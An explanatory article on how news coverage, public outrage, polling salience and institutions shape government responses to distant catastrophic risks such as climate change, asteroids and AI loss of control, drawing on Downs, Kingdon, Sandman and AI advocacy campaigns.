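# How media attention and public outrage shape responses to known but distant catastrophic risks

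## What makes a catastrophic risk known but distant

A known but distant risk is a danger that experts have documented but whose harm lies in the future, is unlikely in any one year, or is hard to picture. Nuclear war, the loss of the ozone layer, asteroid impact, pandemics, climate change and, more recently, loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence have all fit this description for at least part of their history. Some of them are also existential risks, which could end the human species or permanently and drastically reduce its prospects. Political scientists, psychologists and media researchers have studied why governments act early on some of these dangers and late on others, and how much news coverage, public anger, fiction and satire affect the timing.

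The word "known" matters because people can imagine far more catastrophes than anyone could prepare for. Jonathan Wiener (2005), a law professor at Duke University, made this point in a review of Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* and Jared Diamond's *Collapse*. The list of conceivable disasters grows without limit as planners consider lower and lower probabilities. A known danger has evidence behind it, such as a measured trend, a geological record or a mechanism that other specialists have tried and failed to refute. The boundary is blurry. Posner's main examples included both asteroid impact and a particle-accelerator accident that would turn the Earth into a small lump, but only asteroids have left evidence of past events to study.

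### Later, improbable or hard to picture

Climate change is the standard case of a danger distant in time. Olson and Rejeski (2018), in *Slow Threats and Environmental Policy*, use the term "slow threat" for a problem in which small, hardly noticeable changes add up over decades. They put average warming over the past 50 years at 0.13°C per decade, too little for anyone to feel from one year to the next, and compare it with a projection of up to 4.8°C by the end of the century if emissions continue unchecked. Distance in time shrinks as the years pass, but many people who think the effects of warming have already begun still don't expect to be threatened themselves. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, based on interviews from March 2026, reports that 61% of American adults think the effects have begun, while only 45% expect them to threaten their own lives or way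 of life in their lifetime.

In any given year, a large asteroid could strike Earth but almost certainly will not. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) attributes the neglect of such risks to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by what is most vivid in one's own experience. On this account, people treat the threat as unreal, even though a large asteroid killed off the dinosaurs, because nobody alive has seen one approach.

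A small probability of catastrophe can still justify spending because the possible loss is so large. Posner valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion, counting 12 billion lives, half of them in future generations, at a deliberately low $50,000 each. If a hypothetical event had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing that loss, its expected cost would be $600 million a year. Wiener gives $7 million per life as the US government's figure for health regulations. At that value, the expected cost would be $42 billion a year, counting only the six billion people then living.

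Societies can also learn less from rare catastrophes than from gradual ones. A shrinking forest or fishery gives signals, such as rising prices, and Wiener points out that markets and institutions have often responded in time. A sudden, annihilating event gives no signal and allows no second attempt. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) treats this inability to learn from experience as the best case for acting in advance. Wiener adds that although the public usually worries more than experts do about vivid dangers it has lived through, experts worry more about rare catastrophes. There are exceptions, as his earlier review acknowledged. Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and other psychologists have found that people sometimes overstate rare risks when they dread them, so low probability alone does not determine how the public will react.

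Loss of control over AI is remote in yet another way, because most people have no picture of what it would look like and so borrow one. In AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, a Minnesota truck driver used the film "Terminator" to describe machines turning on people, but his own first worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. One interview proves little about the public at large, but it illustrates how people can rely on a film to imagine an unfamiliar harm while worrying first about a familiar one.

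Many dangers are remote in more than one of these ways. An engineered pandemic, for example, is unlikely in a given year and hard to imagine. Whether people ignore such risks because they feel remote is a separate question, which psychologists study as psychological distance.

### Why these risks supply little news

Reporters usually need an event to report. Olson and Rejeski collected the criteria that journalists and journalism teachers give for a newsworthy story, including timeliness, famous people, conflict, immediate death or destruction, human interest and novelty. A distant danger has no victims to interview, no set date and no pictures except artists' impressions and scenes from films. The list comes from teaching material, so it is evidence of how journalists describe their choices, not of what they publish. It does fit examples such as the loss of topsoil. The Cornell ecologist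 David Pimentel estimated that half of the world's topsoil has gone in 150 years, and he explained the lack of alarm by asking who gets excited about dirt.

Preventing a distant catastrophe imposes losses now, on identifiable people. When a climate law closes a mine, reporters can cover the closure, the crowd at the gate and the angry mayor, but they can't cover the flood it prevents in 2070. Olson and Rejeski note that people weigh short-term losses more heavily than long-term ones, even when accepting the short-term loss would prevent a much larger one later. They also note that political appointees in the US government stay for two years on average. An official who backs prevention will rarely be in office when the benefit arrives.

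Media coverage of these risks typically rises with a major scientific report or a disaster, then tends to recede. The political scientist Anthony Downs called this pattern the issue-attention cycle.

### Media attention, public concern and official attention

"Attention" to a risk can mean how much the media publish about it, what the public thinks of it, or what officials do about it. Each can change without the others, and each has its own measures.

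Media attention is the volume of coverage. Researchers usually count the articles that contain certain keywords in certain newspapers, or the minutes that television news gives to a subject. The result depends heavily on which words and outlets they choose. A search for "climate change" counts an article that mentions it once in passing but misses a long report on drought that never uses the phrase. The count also does not record who read the articles. A peak in coverage does not mark a peak in danger either. By Olson and Rejeski's account, coverage of hormone-disrupting chemicals peaked in the mid-1990s, while toxicologists reviewing the field more than a decade later considered themselves at the very beginning of understanding the harm.

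Measuring the volume of coverage leaves out framing, the choice of which aspect of an issue to stress. Framing affects what the problem appears to be and who seems responsible for fixing it. The atmospheric scientist Katharine Hayhoe, whom Olson and Rejeski quote, talks to farmers about drought, to Christians about stewardship and to her Texan friends about jobs in solar energy. With some audiences she never says "climate change". Two newspapers could print the same number of stories on AI in a month, one on lost jobs and the other on machines escaping human control, and leave their readers with different ideas of what the government should do. Framing differs from agenda-setting, which is the influence of coverage on which issues people think are important.

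Public concern is the worry people express when asked about a particular risk, while salience is how high they rank that risk among all the problems they care about. The two can differ greatly. When Gallup asked Americans between March 2 and 18, 2026, how much they worried about global warming or climate change, 44% said a great deal and another 22% a fair amount. In March, Gallup (2026) also asked, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and let respondents give several answers in their own words. The share who mentioned the environment, pollution or climate change rounded to zero, and it did not rise above 1% in any month from January to July.

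Pollsters also use formats between these extremes. Gallup asked voters to rate each issue separately in an October survey, reported in UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. Research!America's *In your opinion, which of the following are the most serious issues* (2026) had people choose three items from a list. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but support for climate change as a priority clearly falls as respondents have to weigh it against other problems.

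| What respondents did | Result for climate change, United States, 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Said how much they worry about it | 44% a great deal, 22% a fair amount | Gallup, March |
| Rated its importance to their vote | 29% extremely important, the lowest of 11 issues | UA.News, on Gallup's October survey |
| Chose the three most serious issues from a list | 14.5% | Research!America |
| Named the top problem in their own words | 0% to 1% (with environment and pollution) | Gallup, January to July |

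None of these is the true level of public interest. A question about worry doesn't make respondents choose between problems, so a person can report worrying a great deal about ten things at once. National averages also hide partisan differences. About six in ten Democrats and Democratic-leaning adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that climate change is a very big problem for the country, while only 6% of Republicans told Gallup that they worry about it a great deal.

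Open-ended survey questions understate distant risks. Gallup asks about problems facing the country "today", which nearly rules out a danger whose harm lies decades ahead. In *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) found that people gave strikingly similar answers whether they were asked about the most important "problem" or the most important "issue". Both sets of answers mostly reflected how bad people thought conditions were at the time, and the paper concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". A risk that has not yet hurt anyone will rank low on any such question, however seriously people take it.

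An economic crisis or a pandemic can also push an issue out of voters' minds when nothing about the issue has changed, according to the political science site Good Authority. In Gallup's monthly figures, mentions of war in the Middle East rose from almost none in February 2026 to 8% in April, then fell to 3% in July. Everyday problems concern people more steadily. In WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, which draws on open-ended answers from 10,492 people since 2023, the economy and inflation lead in both parties. Everyday problems also lead outside the United States. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), which covers 107 countries and areas, puts the economy, work, governance and safety at the top.

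Polls that ask people to choose from a list are hard to compare over time because the options can change. Research!America's figure for climate change fell from 26.4% in 2024 to 14.5%, but "political conflict" went from 27.2% to exactly zero over the same period, which suggests that the options had changed. The fall may therefore not reflect a loss of interest in climate change. *Poll: Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns* (Rowland, 2026) describes a poll whose list grew from 19 items in March to 21 in October. The October survey also shows that issues other than catastrophes can have low salience. Among registered voters, 46% put inflation in their top three issues and 13% put the national debt and government spending there, in a year when the US government spent more on interest than on defence. The opinion analyst Karlyn Bowman attributed the difference to immediacy, since everyone feels prices,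 whereas the debt is abstract.

It is also unclear how much an issue's salience affects votes. In *New Measures of Issue Salience*, Niemi and Bartels examined American survey questions from 1979 and 1980 that let people say how important each issue was to them. Theory predicted that, when judging candidates, voters would give more weight to the issues they called important, but they found no such difference. Even a politician who correctly concludes from polls that a risk has low salience may misjudge whether voters would punish ignoring it.

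A similar gap exists for AI. The closest category in Gallup's open-ended question, the advancement of computers and technology, stayed at or below 1% between January and July 2026. Yet 64% of adults in the later poll AP reported thought AI was developing too fast.

Official attention consists of government hearings, bills, budgets, laws and treaties. Researchers can count all of these, but each count can be misleading. Hearings are easy to hold, and a legislature can hold a dozen without changing anything. A law may pass without the money or inspectors needed to enforce it. Budgets are better evidence of commitment, but spending on one danger is often recorded under a programme with another name, as when a defence budget funds a pandemic laboratory. Routine work by a competent agency may produce no hearings at all, so a well-managed risk can look neglected.

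### Two meanings of outrage

"Outrage" has two technical senses, and arguments about it often go wrong because people are using different ones. Peter Sandman, a risk communication specialist, used the word for everything about a risk that upsets people apart from its expected harm, such as that it is unfamiliar, imposed on them, or managed by people they distrust. Researchers who study social media usually mean moral outrage, which is anger at a perceived wrongdoer.

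Outrage in Sandman's sense and anger at wrongdoing can each occur without the other. Residents near a planned nuclear waste store may feel outrage in his sense, because nobody asked them and the technology is unfamiliar, without thinking that anyone has done wrong. Long after a chemical leak has stopped being dangerous, people can still be furious with an official who lied about it.

Olson and Rejeski note that influenza sometimes kills more than 40,000 Americans in a year without much public concern, but if terrorists killed even 40 people with a biological weapon, the story would crowd out all others. Climate change does not easily provoke moral outrage. The campaigner George Marshall calls it a "perfect crime everyone contributes to but for which no one has a motive". Activists who blame oil companies are choosing a frame that gives it a culprit. An asteroid strike would have no culprit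 unless a government knew about the asteroid and did nothing.

### Where the disagreement lies

One view holds that public pressure is necessary because governments put off paying for prevention until voters, campaigners and the press make delay politically worse than paying. Another holds that attention always fades, and that only institutions such as treaties, agencies and standing budgets last long enough to deal with a slow or rare danger. A third holds that alarm itself does harm by directing money and effort to the dangers that frighten or anger people most, rather than to those likely to do the most harm.

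The three disagree on questions that evidence can at least partly answer. Does news coverage change what governments do, or does it follow what they were already doing? Do people neglect these risks because they feel remote, or for some other reason? Can a film or a satire change opinion, and does policy change with it? Did lasting protections come from public alarm or from expert work that few people noticed? AI is a current test of the same disagreement, including over what the early warnings achieved and whether the incidents of 2026 turned concern into rules.

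## The view that governments act only under public pressure

On this view, only angry voters can get governments to act on a distant danger. The people who would pay for prevention know who they are, but the people it would save do not, and many of them are not yet born. Supporters can point to the campaigns against nuclear fallout and ozone-destroying chemicals, which preceded treaties, and to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that reached a huge audience.

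### Who decides when voters aren't watching

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan set their rules on corporate takeovers, a subject that few voters follow. He found that organised managers got to make the rules, and attributed this to their lobbying capacity and to legislators' deference rather than to campaign donations. In the closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012), he writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

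*Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, uses Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal, to illustrate this change. Accounting firms' conflicts of interest had been a dull technical matter until the scandal made the public care about them. Quiet lobbying then lost most of its power over the outcome.

Supporters of public alarm apply this finding to catastrophic risks. They argue that if few voters keep track of the rules on carbon emissions or on training AI systems, the companies that would pay for stricter rules have the most influence over them, and those companies gain from delay. David Sirota, who co-wrote the story of the satire *Don't Look Up*, takes a similar view of American politics in general. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *I Challenged DON'T LOOK UP's Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI*, that big money leaves middle- and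 working-class people barely represented, and that concentrated power needs countervailing powers. His example was the labour movement of the mid-twentieth century. However, unions had members, dues and the ability to strike, so they are better evidence for the effect of organisation than for the effect of outrage.

Culpepper's cases concern takeovers and executive pay rather than disaster prevention, so applying his finding to catastrophes is an inference. The argument also works only where an organised group profits from delay. Oil producers and AI developers may fit, but no industry profits from undetected asteroids, so lobbying can't explain neglect of that risk. A more vocal public doesn't drive lobbyists out of politics, either. *Quiet Politics* appeared before the recent wave of populism, and a decade later *Quiet politics in tumultuous times* judged that lobbying on issues that get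 little public attention "seems alive and well".

### Policy windows and the Exxon Valdez

Even a government under pressure needs a policy to enact. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis trace the best-known account of how problems are matched with proposals to John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon built on the 1972 "garbage can" model. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) explains that in this model, problems, solutions and decision-makers exist independently of one another and combine unpredictably.

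Kingdon described three streams that run through politics at the same time. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to see as needing action. The policy stream consists of proposals that experts and analysts have worked out, sometimes long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, interest-group campaigns and shifts in the public mood. A policy window is the brief period when all three come together and a government can adopt something it would have ignored earlier. Policy entrepreneurs keep a proposal ready and push it when the window opens.

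The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 is a good example. Kurtz (2004), in *Coastal Oil Pollution*, writes that controls on coastal spills had languished for decades in a few congressional subcommittees friendly to the industry. On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil. Officials could no longer overlook the problem, and pictures of oil-soaked birds and dying sea otters changed the politics. Notthoff, in *Spill sparks reform, leaves lasting scar*, recalls that Congress revived and passed legislation that had been deadlocked for ten years. President George H. W. Bush signed the act on August 18, 1990, according to the US ocean agency NOAA (2015).

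Opponents used the 17 months in between to delay the bill. In June 1990, *Oil Slicks* (Ridgeway, 1990) reported from Washington that shipping and oil interests had stalled it in the committee where the House and Senate reconcile their versions. Oil companies objected to a requirement for sturdier tankers. During the negotiations, another tanker, the Mega Borg, spilled about four million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico near Galveston, Texas.

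Later scholars have split Kingdon's window in two to allow for fights of this kind. Herweg and colleagues, whose 2015 work Signé summarises, distinguish an agenda window, when a problem and a proposal come together, from a decision window, when supporters have to get the proposal past party politics and vetoes. The Exxon Valdez spill opened the agenda window, and the oil companies were still fighting in the decision window 15 months later. A campaign that gets an issue onto the front page may therefore still have more than half its work left to do.

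Kurtz warns against crediting the spill alone. He concludes that crises can play an instrumental part, mixed with other short-term and long-term factors. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article in a natural-resources journal, places the act among laws prompted by disasters, including the Superfund clean-up law after the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal and an American emergency-planning law after the Bhopal gas disaster in India. Such a list leaves out disasters that no law followed. Signé cites Thomas Birkland's 1998 finding that focusing events don't automatically open windows for policy change. Much depends on whether the public is already interested, whether the cause is clear and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise.

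Birkland's finding is a reason to campaign before anything has gone wrong, and it counts against the idea that public alarm is enough to make governments act. Public anger is not necessary in Kingdon's model, since a change of government can also open a policy window.

If governments waited for an existential catastrophe before acting, it would be too late to prevent it. Campaigners have to hope that a smaller incident, or alarm without any incident, will create enough public pressure to make governments act, as the oil-soaked birds did.

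### Raising outrage on purpose

Peter Sandman's work on risk communication offers a method for causing alarm without a disaster. *Risk = Hazard + Outrage* (Sandman, 1998) defines risk as hazard, meaning the death rate, plus outrage. The formula is not meant for calculation, since outrage has no unit. Sandman argues that people who fear a statistically small danger aren't necessarily ignorant, because they are judging more than the number of deaths.

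Sandman thinks hazard and outrage, the two halves of his risk formula, have little to do with each other. Sandman (1994) put the correlation between public concern and actual harm at around 0.2, which means harm accounts for only 4% of the variation in concern. That figure covers deaths, illness and damage to ecosystems, so it can't show whether people worry too little about a catastrophe that hasn't yet caused any harm.

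CAREline (2002), a newsletter of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, printed Sandman's list of 12 main outrage factors. People find a risk more upsetting when it is coerced rather than voluntary, industrial rather than natural, exotic rather than familiar, or catastrophic rather than chronic. They also react more strongly to risks that are memorable, dreaded, unknowable, unfair, morally relevant or controlled by others. Untrustworthy sources of information and an unresponsive complaints process also increase outrage.

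By these criteria, two dangers that could each kill everyone may arouse very different amounts of outrage. An asteroid is natural and nobody imposed it, whereas advanced AI is industrial, exotic and controlled by a few companies. Campaigners on AI therefore have more sources of outrage to draw on than astronomers do, whichever danger is greater.

Sandman sorts risk communication into four situations by how dangerous a risk is and how upset people are. The table follows *Four Kinds of Risk Communication* (Sandman, 2003) and uses the names from his website for the first three situations.

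| Situation | Hazard | Outrage | What the communicator tries to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution advocacy | High | Low | Alert people who aren't upset enough |
| Outrage management | Low | High | Calm people by listening, apologising and sharing control |
| Crisis communication | High | High | Help people bear their fear and give them something to do |
| Stakeholder relations | Medium | Medium | Discuss the issue openly with interested people |

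Most known but distant risks belong in the first row, at least for those who accept the experts' warnings. The audience is huge, inattentive and uninterested in arguing back, so a long technical explanation will not reach it. Sandman recommends brief messages through the mass media, and adds that for serious hazards "this usually means provoking more outrage". His *Precaution Advocacy* describes the aim as arousing "some healthy outrage" so that people take precautions or demand them from others.

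Sandman's own example is radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses and causes cancer. Officials feared that warnings would cause panic. Sandman and his colleague Neil Weinstein expected apathy instead, and began researching how to persuade people to test their homes. Sandman also says that when a very unlikely but enormous risk arouses outrage, people focus on its size and exaggerate it. Otherwise, they focus on its low probability and dismiss it.

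People with the opposite aim can use the same formula. Sandman spent much of his later career on calming the public about small hazards, and the 1998 summary is mostly advice to risk managers on how to reduce outrage. He also objects to some alarms. He thinks American health officials have exaggerated the dangers of e-cigarettes so badly that they may scare people into smoking instead.

Sandman's method requires someone to judge the hazard first, and his formula doesn't help with that judgement. Two people can therefore agree with everything he says about outrage and still recommend opposite campaigns. Someone who believes that AI could cause human extinction will conclude that the public should be more concerned, while someone who thinks the danger is fanciful will conclude that the same public is already too frightened and needs reassurance.

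### What AI campaigners ask people to do

ControlAI, which campaigns in Britain and the United States, wants a global ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Its strategy, set out in *The Direct Institutional Plan*, is to design policies, then inform everyone relevant in the democratic process, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and ask them to take a stance. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, its staff in Britain brief parliamentarians one at a time about extinction risk and ask them to publicly support binding regulation.

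Advocacy groups want members of the public to put pressure on officials. ControlAI's *How to Help* asks them to contact officials, use their own networks to reach those without a public address, and hand over a policy brief. *Take Action on AI*, a web page from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), offers a simpler route by looking up visitors' representatives and helping to send them a message. The *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* counts more than 160,000 messages from over 30,000 people, and more than 110 UK lawmakers in support, about half of those its staff briefed. These are the group's own figures. They measure activity and declared support, and declaring support is much easier for a lawmaker than voting for a binding rule.

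The campaigners disagree about what stands in their way. ControlAI's report describes an "awareness gap". PauseAI, which wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until it is safe and under democratic control, thinks enough people are already aware. Its *Theory of Change* claims that 86% of AI researchers consider the control problem real and important, and that most of the public already wants AI to slow down. PauseAI instead blames race dynamics, in which companies and countries each want the most powerful AI first because it is so valuable.

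This difference affects tactics. If legislators don't know about the danger, a good briefing might be enough. If companies and governments know and race anyway, someone has to make racing politically damaging. In the comments on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a commenter from ControlAI agreed that only a strong public movement driving government regulation could solve the problem, and described the group's plan to inform both the public and lawmakers. A critic replied that the plan was wrong and that the objection concerned "mistake vs conflict theory", the question of whether bad policy comes from error or from opposed interests. Culpepper's findings support the conflict view, since the managers he studied won through lobbying and deference. But deference comes partly from ignorance, so briefings could reduce it.

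PauseAI's British branch concentrates on organising people who are already worried, and expects its growth to come more from AI progress than from its own persuasion. *One Year of PauseAI UK* describes a march of around 300 people past OpenAI's London offices in February 2026, which the branch organised with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms of AI. ControlAI has a narrower focus and declines to support moratoriums on data centres because they would not remove the extinction risk.

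Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff on whether attention to AI on social media shaped the agenda of the US Congress. Legislators' attention followed public attention when people discussed the economic side of AI, but not when they discussed its ethics. Extinction doesn't fit neatly into either category, but the result still counts against the idea that more public attention of any kind will influence a legislature. It also gives campaigners a reason to work with people worried about jobs.

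Campaigners themselves use the idea of Kingdon's window. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* argues that a movement must build the capacity to turn a sudden opportunity into political change before the opportunity comes. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, makes a similar point about proposals, arguing that it is too late to start inventing a solution once attention has suddenly shifted to a problem. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, applied this to the Congress elected in November 2026. He wants people to draft good AI laws now because he expects legislators to become much more willing to act after the next "warning shot", an incident alarming enough to change minds.

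### Whether publicity creates opponents

Publicity can also backfire. It may tie an issue to one party and turn the other party's voters against it, or prompt an industry to organise against rules it would otherwise have tolerated. Protests can put off people who were inclined to agree.

*Explaining the Joke*, an essay defending PauseAI, argues that when bystanders like the cause but dislike the methods, their approval of the cause is what matters. It also claims that fringe groups do not harm moderate ones, and that politicians mainly need to know their constituents will back them. One reader replied that bystanders might have already approved of the cause before the protest and approved of it less afterward because of the protest, citing experiments in which extreme tactics reduced support for a movement, apparently because observers thought the protesters immoral and identified with them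 less. The reader's argument is stronger, since approval after a protest does not show whether the protest raised or lowered it. But the experiments tested extreme tactics, so their results may not apply to PauseAI, which neither endorses nor engages in disruptive civil disobedience.

Protests against genetically modified crops are a closer comparison. According to *Go Mobilize?*, these small protests, like AI protests, won coverage far out of proportion to their size, and trigger events then rapidly shifted opinion and helped turn Europe towards regulation. The essay argues that pressure on the companies themselves is less promising, because AI developers respond less to short-term profit than biotechnology firms did.

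Opinion polls have so far offered little support for the charge of polarisation. Wiblin cites figures showing that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Counter-mobilisation is harder to dismiss, though campaigners can reply that the industry organised long ago. Khanal and colleagues (2025), whom Signé cites, call large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" that promote some problems over others, offer their own platforms as solutions, and pay for lobbying and research. A quiet campaign would still face these companies, but without voters' support.

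Despite the agreement among voters, President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House. Wiblin doubts that current concern can produce those numbers for rules strong enough to matter. He thinks another shock might, but he expects the politics after it to be rougher. Legislators new to the subject would take over from specialists, and the public might be angry enough to want AI companies obstructed whether or not that made anyone safer.

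## The view that attention fades and only institutions last

People who trust institutions can accept that public anger sometimes forces a government to act, but they doubt the anger will last until the work is done. Cutting emissions or watching for new diseases takes staff and money for decades, while public alarm may last only months. On this view, a burst of alarm is a short chance to set up an agency, a treaty or a standing budget that will continue after most people have lost interest.

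### Downs's five stages

In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) asked how long Americans would stay interested in the environment. Their interest had shot up within a few years, much faster than the environment had changed. He thought most "crises" in American domestic life reflected a cycle of rising interest and then boredom more than any change in real conditions. In this cycle, an issue almost always goes through five stages in the same order, though the length of each varies.

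In the pre-problem stage, conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public isn't paying attention. Downs thought conditions were usually far worse during this stage than when the public noticed them, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples. This part of his account doesn't fit a danger that grows while people ignore it.

Dramatic events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, can then start the second stage, which Downs called alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. People are frightened but also confident that society can do something effective fairly soon. Downs attributed this confidence partly to the pressure on American politicians to claim that every problem can be solved without changing the structure of society.

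In the third stage, people gradually realise that solving the problem would take a great deal of money and major sacrifices by large groups. This is because part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit some people, often millions of them. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, but they also let people get around, and Americans kept buying them. Technology can sometimes remove the harm without anyone giving up much, and Americans tend to assume at first that it always will.

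Interest then declines, so gradually that the fourth stage is hard to tell from the third. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, and others get bored. By then, another issue is usually in the stage of alarmed discovery. Interest can fade quickly even when a disaster has visible victims. Salon (2010) recounted that less than two weeks after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, CNN's Sanjay Gupta predicted that people would lose interest and stop watching.

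Finally, the issue enters the post-problem stage, a long limbo in which the public pays it less attention, with occasional revivals.

### Applying Downs's conditions to climate change

Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle, those with three features at least to some degree. First, most people don't suffer from the problem directly. In his examples, the sufferers numbered in the millions but usually made up less than 15% of the population. Second, the arrangements that cause the suffering bring significant benefits to a majority or a powerful minority. Car owners and the highway lobby, for instance, gained from a ban on spending fuel-tax revenue on public transport that the urban poor desperately needed. Third, the problem isn't exciting, or no longer is. Television showed the riots every night, and interest in their causes dropped sharply when the riots or the coverage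 ended.

Climate change has the second feature. Fossil fuels heat homes and move goods for most of the population, and they also benefit a powerful minority, the companies that sell them.

The first feature, that only a minority suffers from the problem, fits warming only for now. In a rich country, relatively few people suffer serious harm from warming in any one year, but they could become a majority, and Downs's account would then give no reason to expect indifference. Until then, the people at risk are in a weaker position than the minorities he had in mind, because many of the people warming will hurt in 2070 have not been born, whereas the urban poor of 1972 could vote or protest.

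Climate change fits the third feature least well. A slow rise in the average temperature is dull, but fires, floods and heatwaves provide dramatic pictures and keep happening. If Downs was right about why interest in the riots fell, interest in climate change should rise repeatedly instead of fading once.

Asteroids lack the second feature, since nobody benefits from the danger. Searching for them also doesn't require any large group to change how it lives. People may still get bored with the subject, but they have little reason to turn away from it to avoid making sacrifices.

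### What a peak in attention leaves behind

Downs thought an issue kept some of its gains after public interest faded. While interest is high, the government may create new institutions, programmes and policies, which he wrote "almost always persist" and often have some effect after the public has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded during President Johnson's War on Poverty. Poverty had faded as a public issue by 1972, but the office still existed and many of its programmes had done well, though with far less money than was needed to reduce poverty decisively. Downs added that problems that have been through the cycle almost always get more attention and effort, on average, than those the public has yet to discover.

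The office he used as an example did not last much longer. Congress replaced it in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, although Head Start, a preschool programme the office had launched, outlived both. The Environmental Protection Agency, which President Nixon created in 1970 when concern about pollution was high, has been much more durable.

In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) classified 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Nearly every policy area had at least one clear peak decade for these changes. Activity fell after the peak but did not return to its old level. In the five areas they compared, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

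The 66% is weaker support for Downs than it looks. Two of the five areas were defence and international affairs, where activity peaked in the 1940s during the Second World War and the Cold War followed. The "decades" also differ in length, because the data begin in 1933 and the authors counted everything from 1970 to mid-1982 as the 1970s. Dividing their counts by the number of years shows that changes to welfare bodies roughly doubled after the 1960s peak, from about one a year to two. Changes to transport bodies fell from about 2.2 a year to 1.8.

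The organisations themselves did not always persist either. The government often replaced them with others that did similar work. In commerce, which included labour, replacements rose from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. Environmental bodies fared worse. Of the 22 changes to them between 1970 and mid-1982, 11 were abolitions, a figure found by subtracting new and replacement organisations from the total. The count gives a small office the same weight as a large agency, so it can't show how much environmental protection the country lost. But it suggests that Downs's "almost always" was too strong, even in the field he was writing about.

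Peters and Hogwood suggest several reasons for this turnover. One is that governments make mistakes when they do a great deal in a short time, and later have to design something better. This is a drawback of building institutions when attention peaks, but governments that wait until people have calmed down may build none.

Supporters of institutions can respond by designing a new body to keep working after public attention fades. If its budget runs for several years, opponents have to take action to cut it. Legal deadlines make delay a breach of law that a court or a rival politician can cite. And if the body must report regularly to the legislature, officials will hear about the danger even when nothing has happened to remind them of it.

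Existing organisations also acquire defenders. Peters and Hogwood note that staff want to keep their jobs, and that a programme's beneficiaries often have a right to be consulted about changes to it. Programmes that guard against distant risks are at a disadvantage here, because hardly anyone notices the loss of protection against a pandemic that hasn't begun, whereas pensioners notice when a government cuts their pensions. Voters have also rarely rewarded preparedness.

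The timing of the law also matters. Peters and Hogwood note that Downs never made clear whether the government acts before or after the public grasps the cost. If it acts first, agencies and programmes already exist when enthusiasm cools, and they don't automatically shut down. This is an argument for legislating quickly, though a critic could fairly object that doing so commits voters to sacrifices they have not yet thought about.

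### Repeated peaks and the limits of the model

Polls from the years after the first Earth Day, the mass environmental demonstration of April 1970, support part of Downs's account. The magazine *Resources* reported that the share of Americans who named pollution as a top problem fell sharply after 1970, apparently because other issues had come to dominate the news. When pollsters asked directly about the environment, however, they found strong and even growing concern. Clifford and Lowe (1980), in *The Countryside in 1980*, reported that alarm had also diminished in Britain but support for the environmental movement remained strong.

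Downs was therefore right that public attention to the issue would fade, but "bored" poorly describes people who still cared when asked. An agency with strong but inattentive supporters is safer than one with none, as long as someone alerts them when it is in danger.

Observers disagreed about how long the first environmental peak lasted. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows thought the media had kept up the "hype" for almost a decade after 1970. *Resources* reported little prominent coverage after 1972, apart from the occasional oil spill. Downs expected the environmental cycle to last longer than most, according to the conservative blog Power Line.

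McComas and Shanahan (1999), in *Telling Stories About Global Climate Change*, analysed how coverage of global warming in the New York Times and the Washington Post changed over the cycle, using articles from 1980 to 1995. The dangers and consequences of warming were more prominent while coverage was rising. Disputes between scientists got more space once coverage had levelled off, and the economics of dealing with the problem got more space both then and as coverage declined. The move from alarm to cost resembles Downs's second and third stages. But Downs was describing what the public came to realise, and coverage in two newspapers can't show whether readers lost interest because of the cost or journalists needed a new story.

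Western media attention to climate change has also peaked more than once. The geographer Mike Hulme (2022), in *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?*, listed surges in 1989–91, 2006–09, 2015–16 and 2019–21, and thought the last was ending. Sky News had launched a daily climate show in April 2021, ahead of the UN climate conference in Glasgow that November. About a year later it moved the show from 8.30 in the evening to 3.30 in the afternoon. By then viewers had the rising cost of living and the war in Ukraine to worry about, and Hulme believed that the protest movements of 2019 were losing energy. He also argued that predictions of human extinction from climate change were misguided and that the media could not sustain such a story for long.

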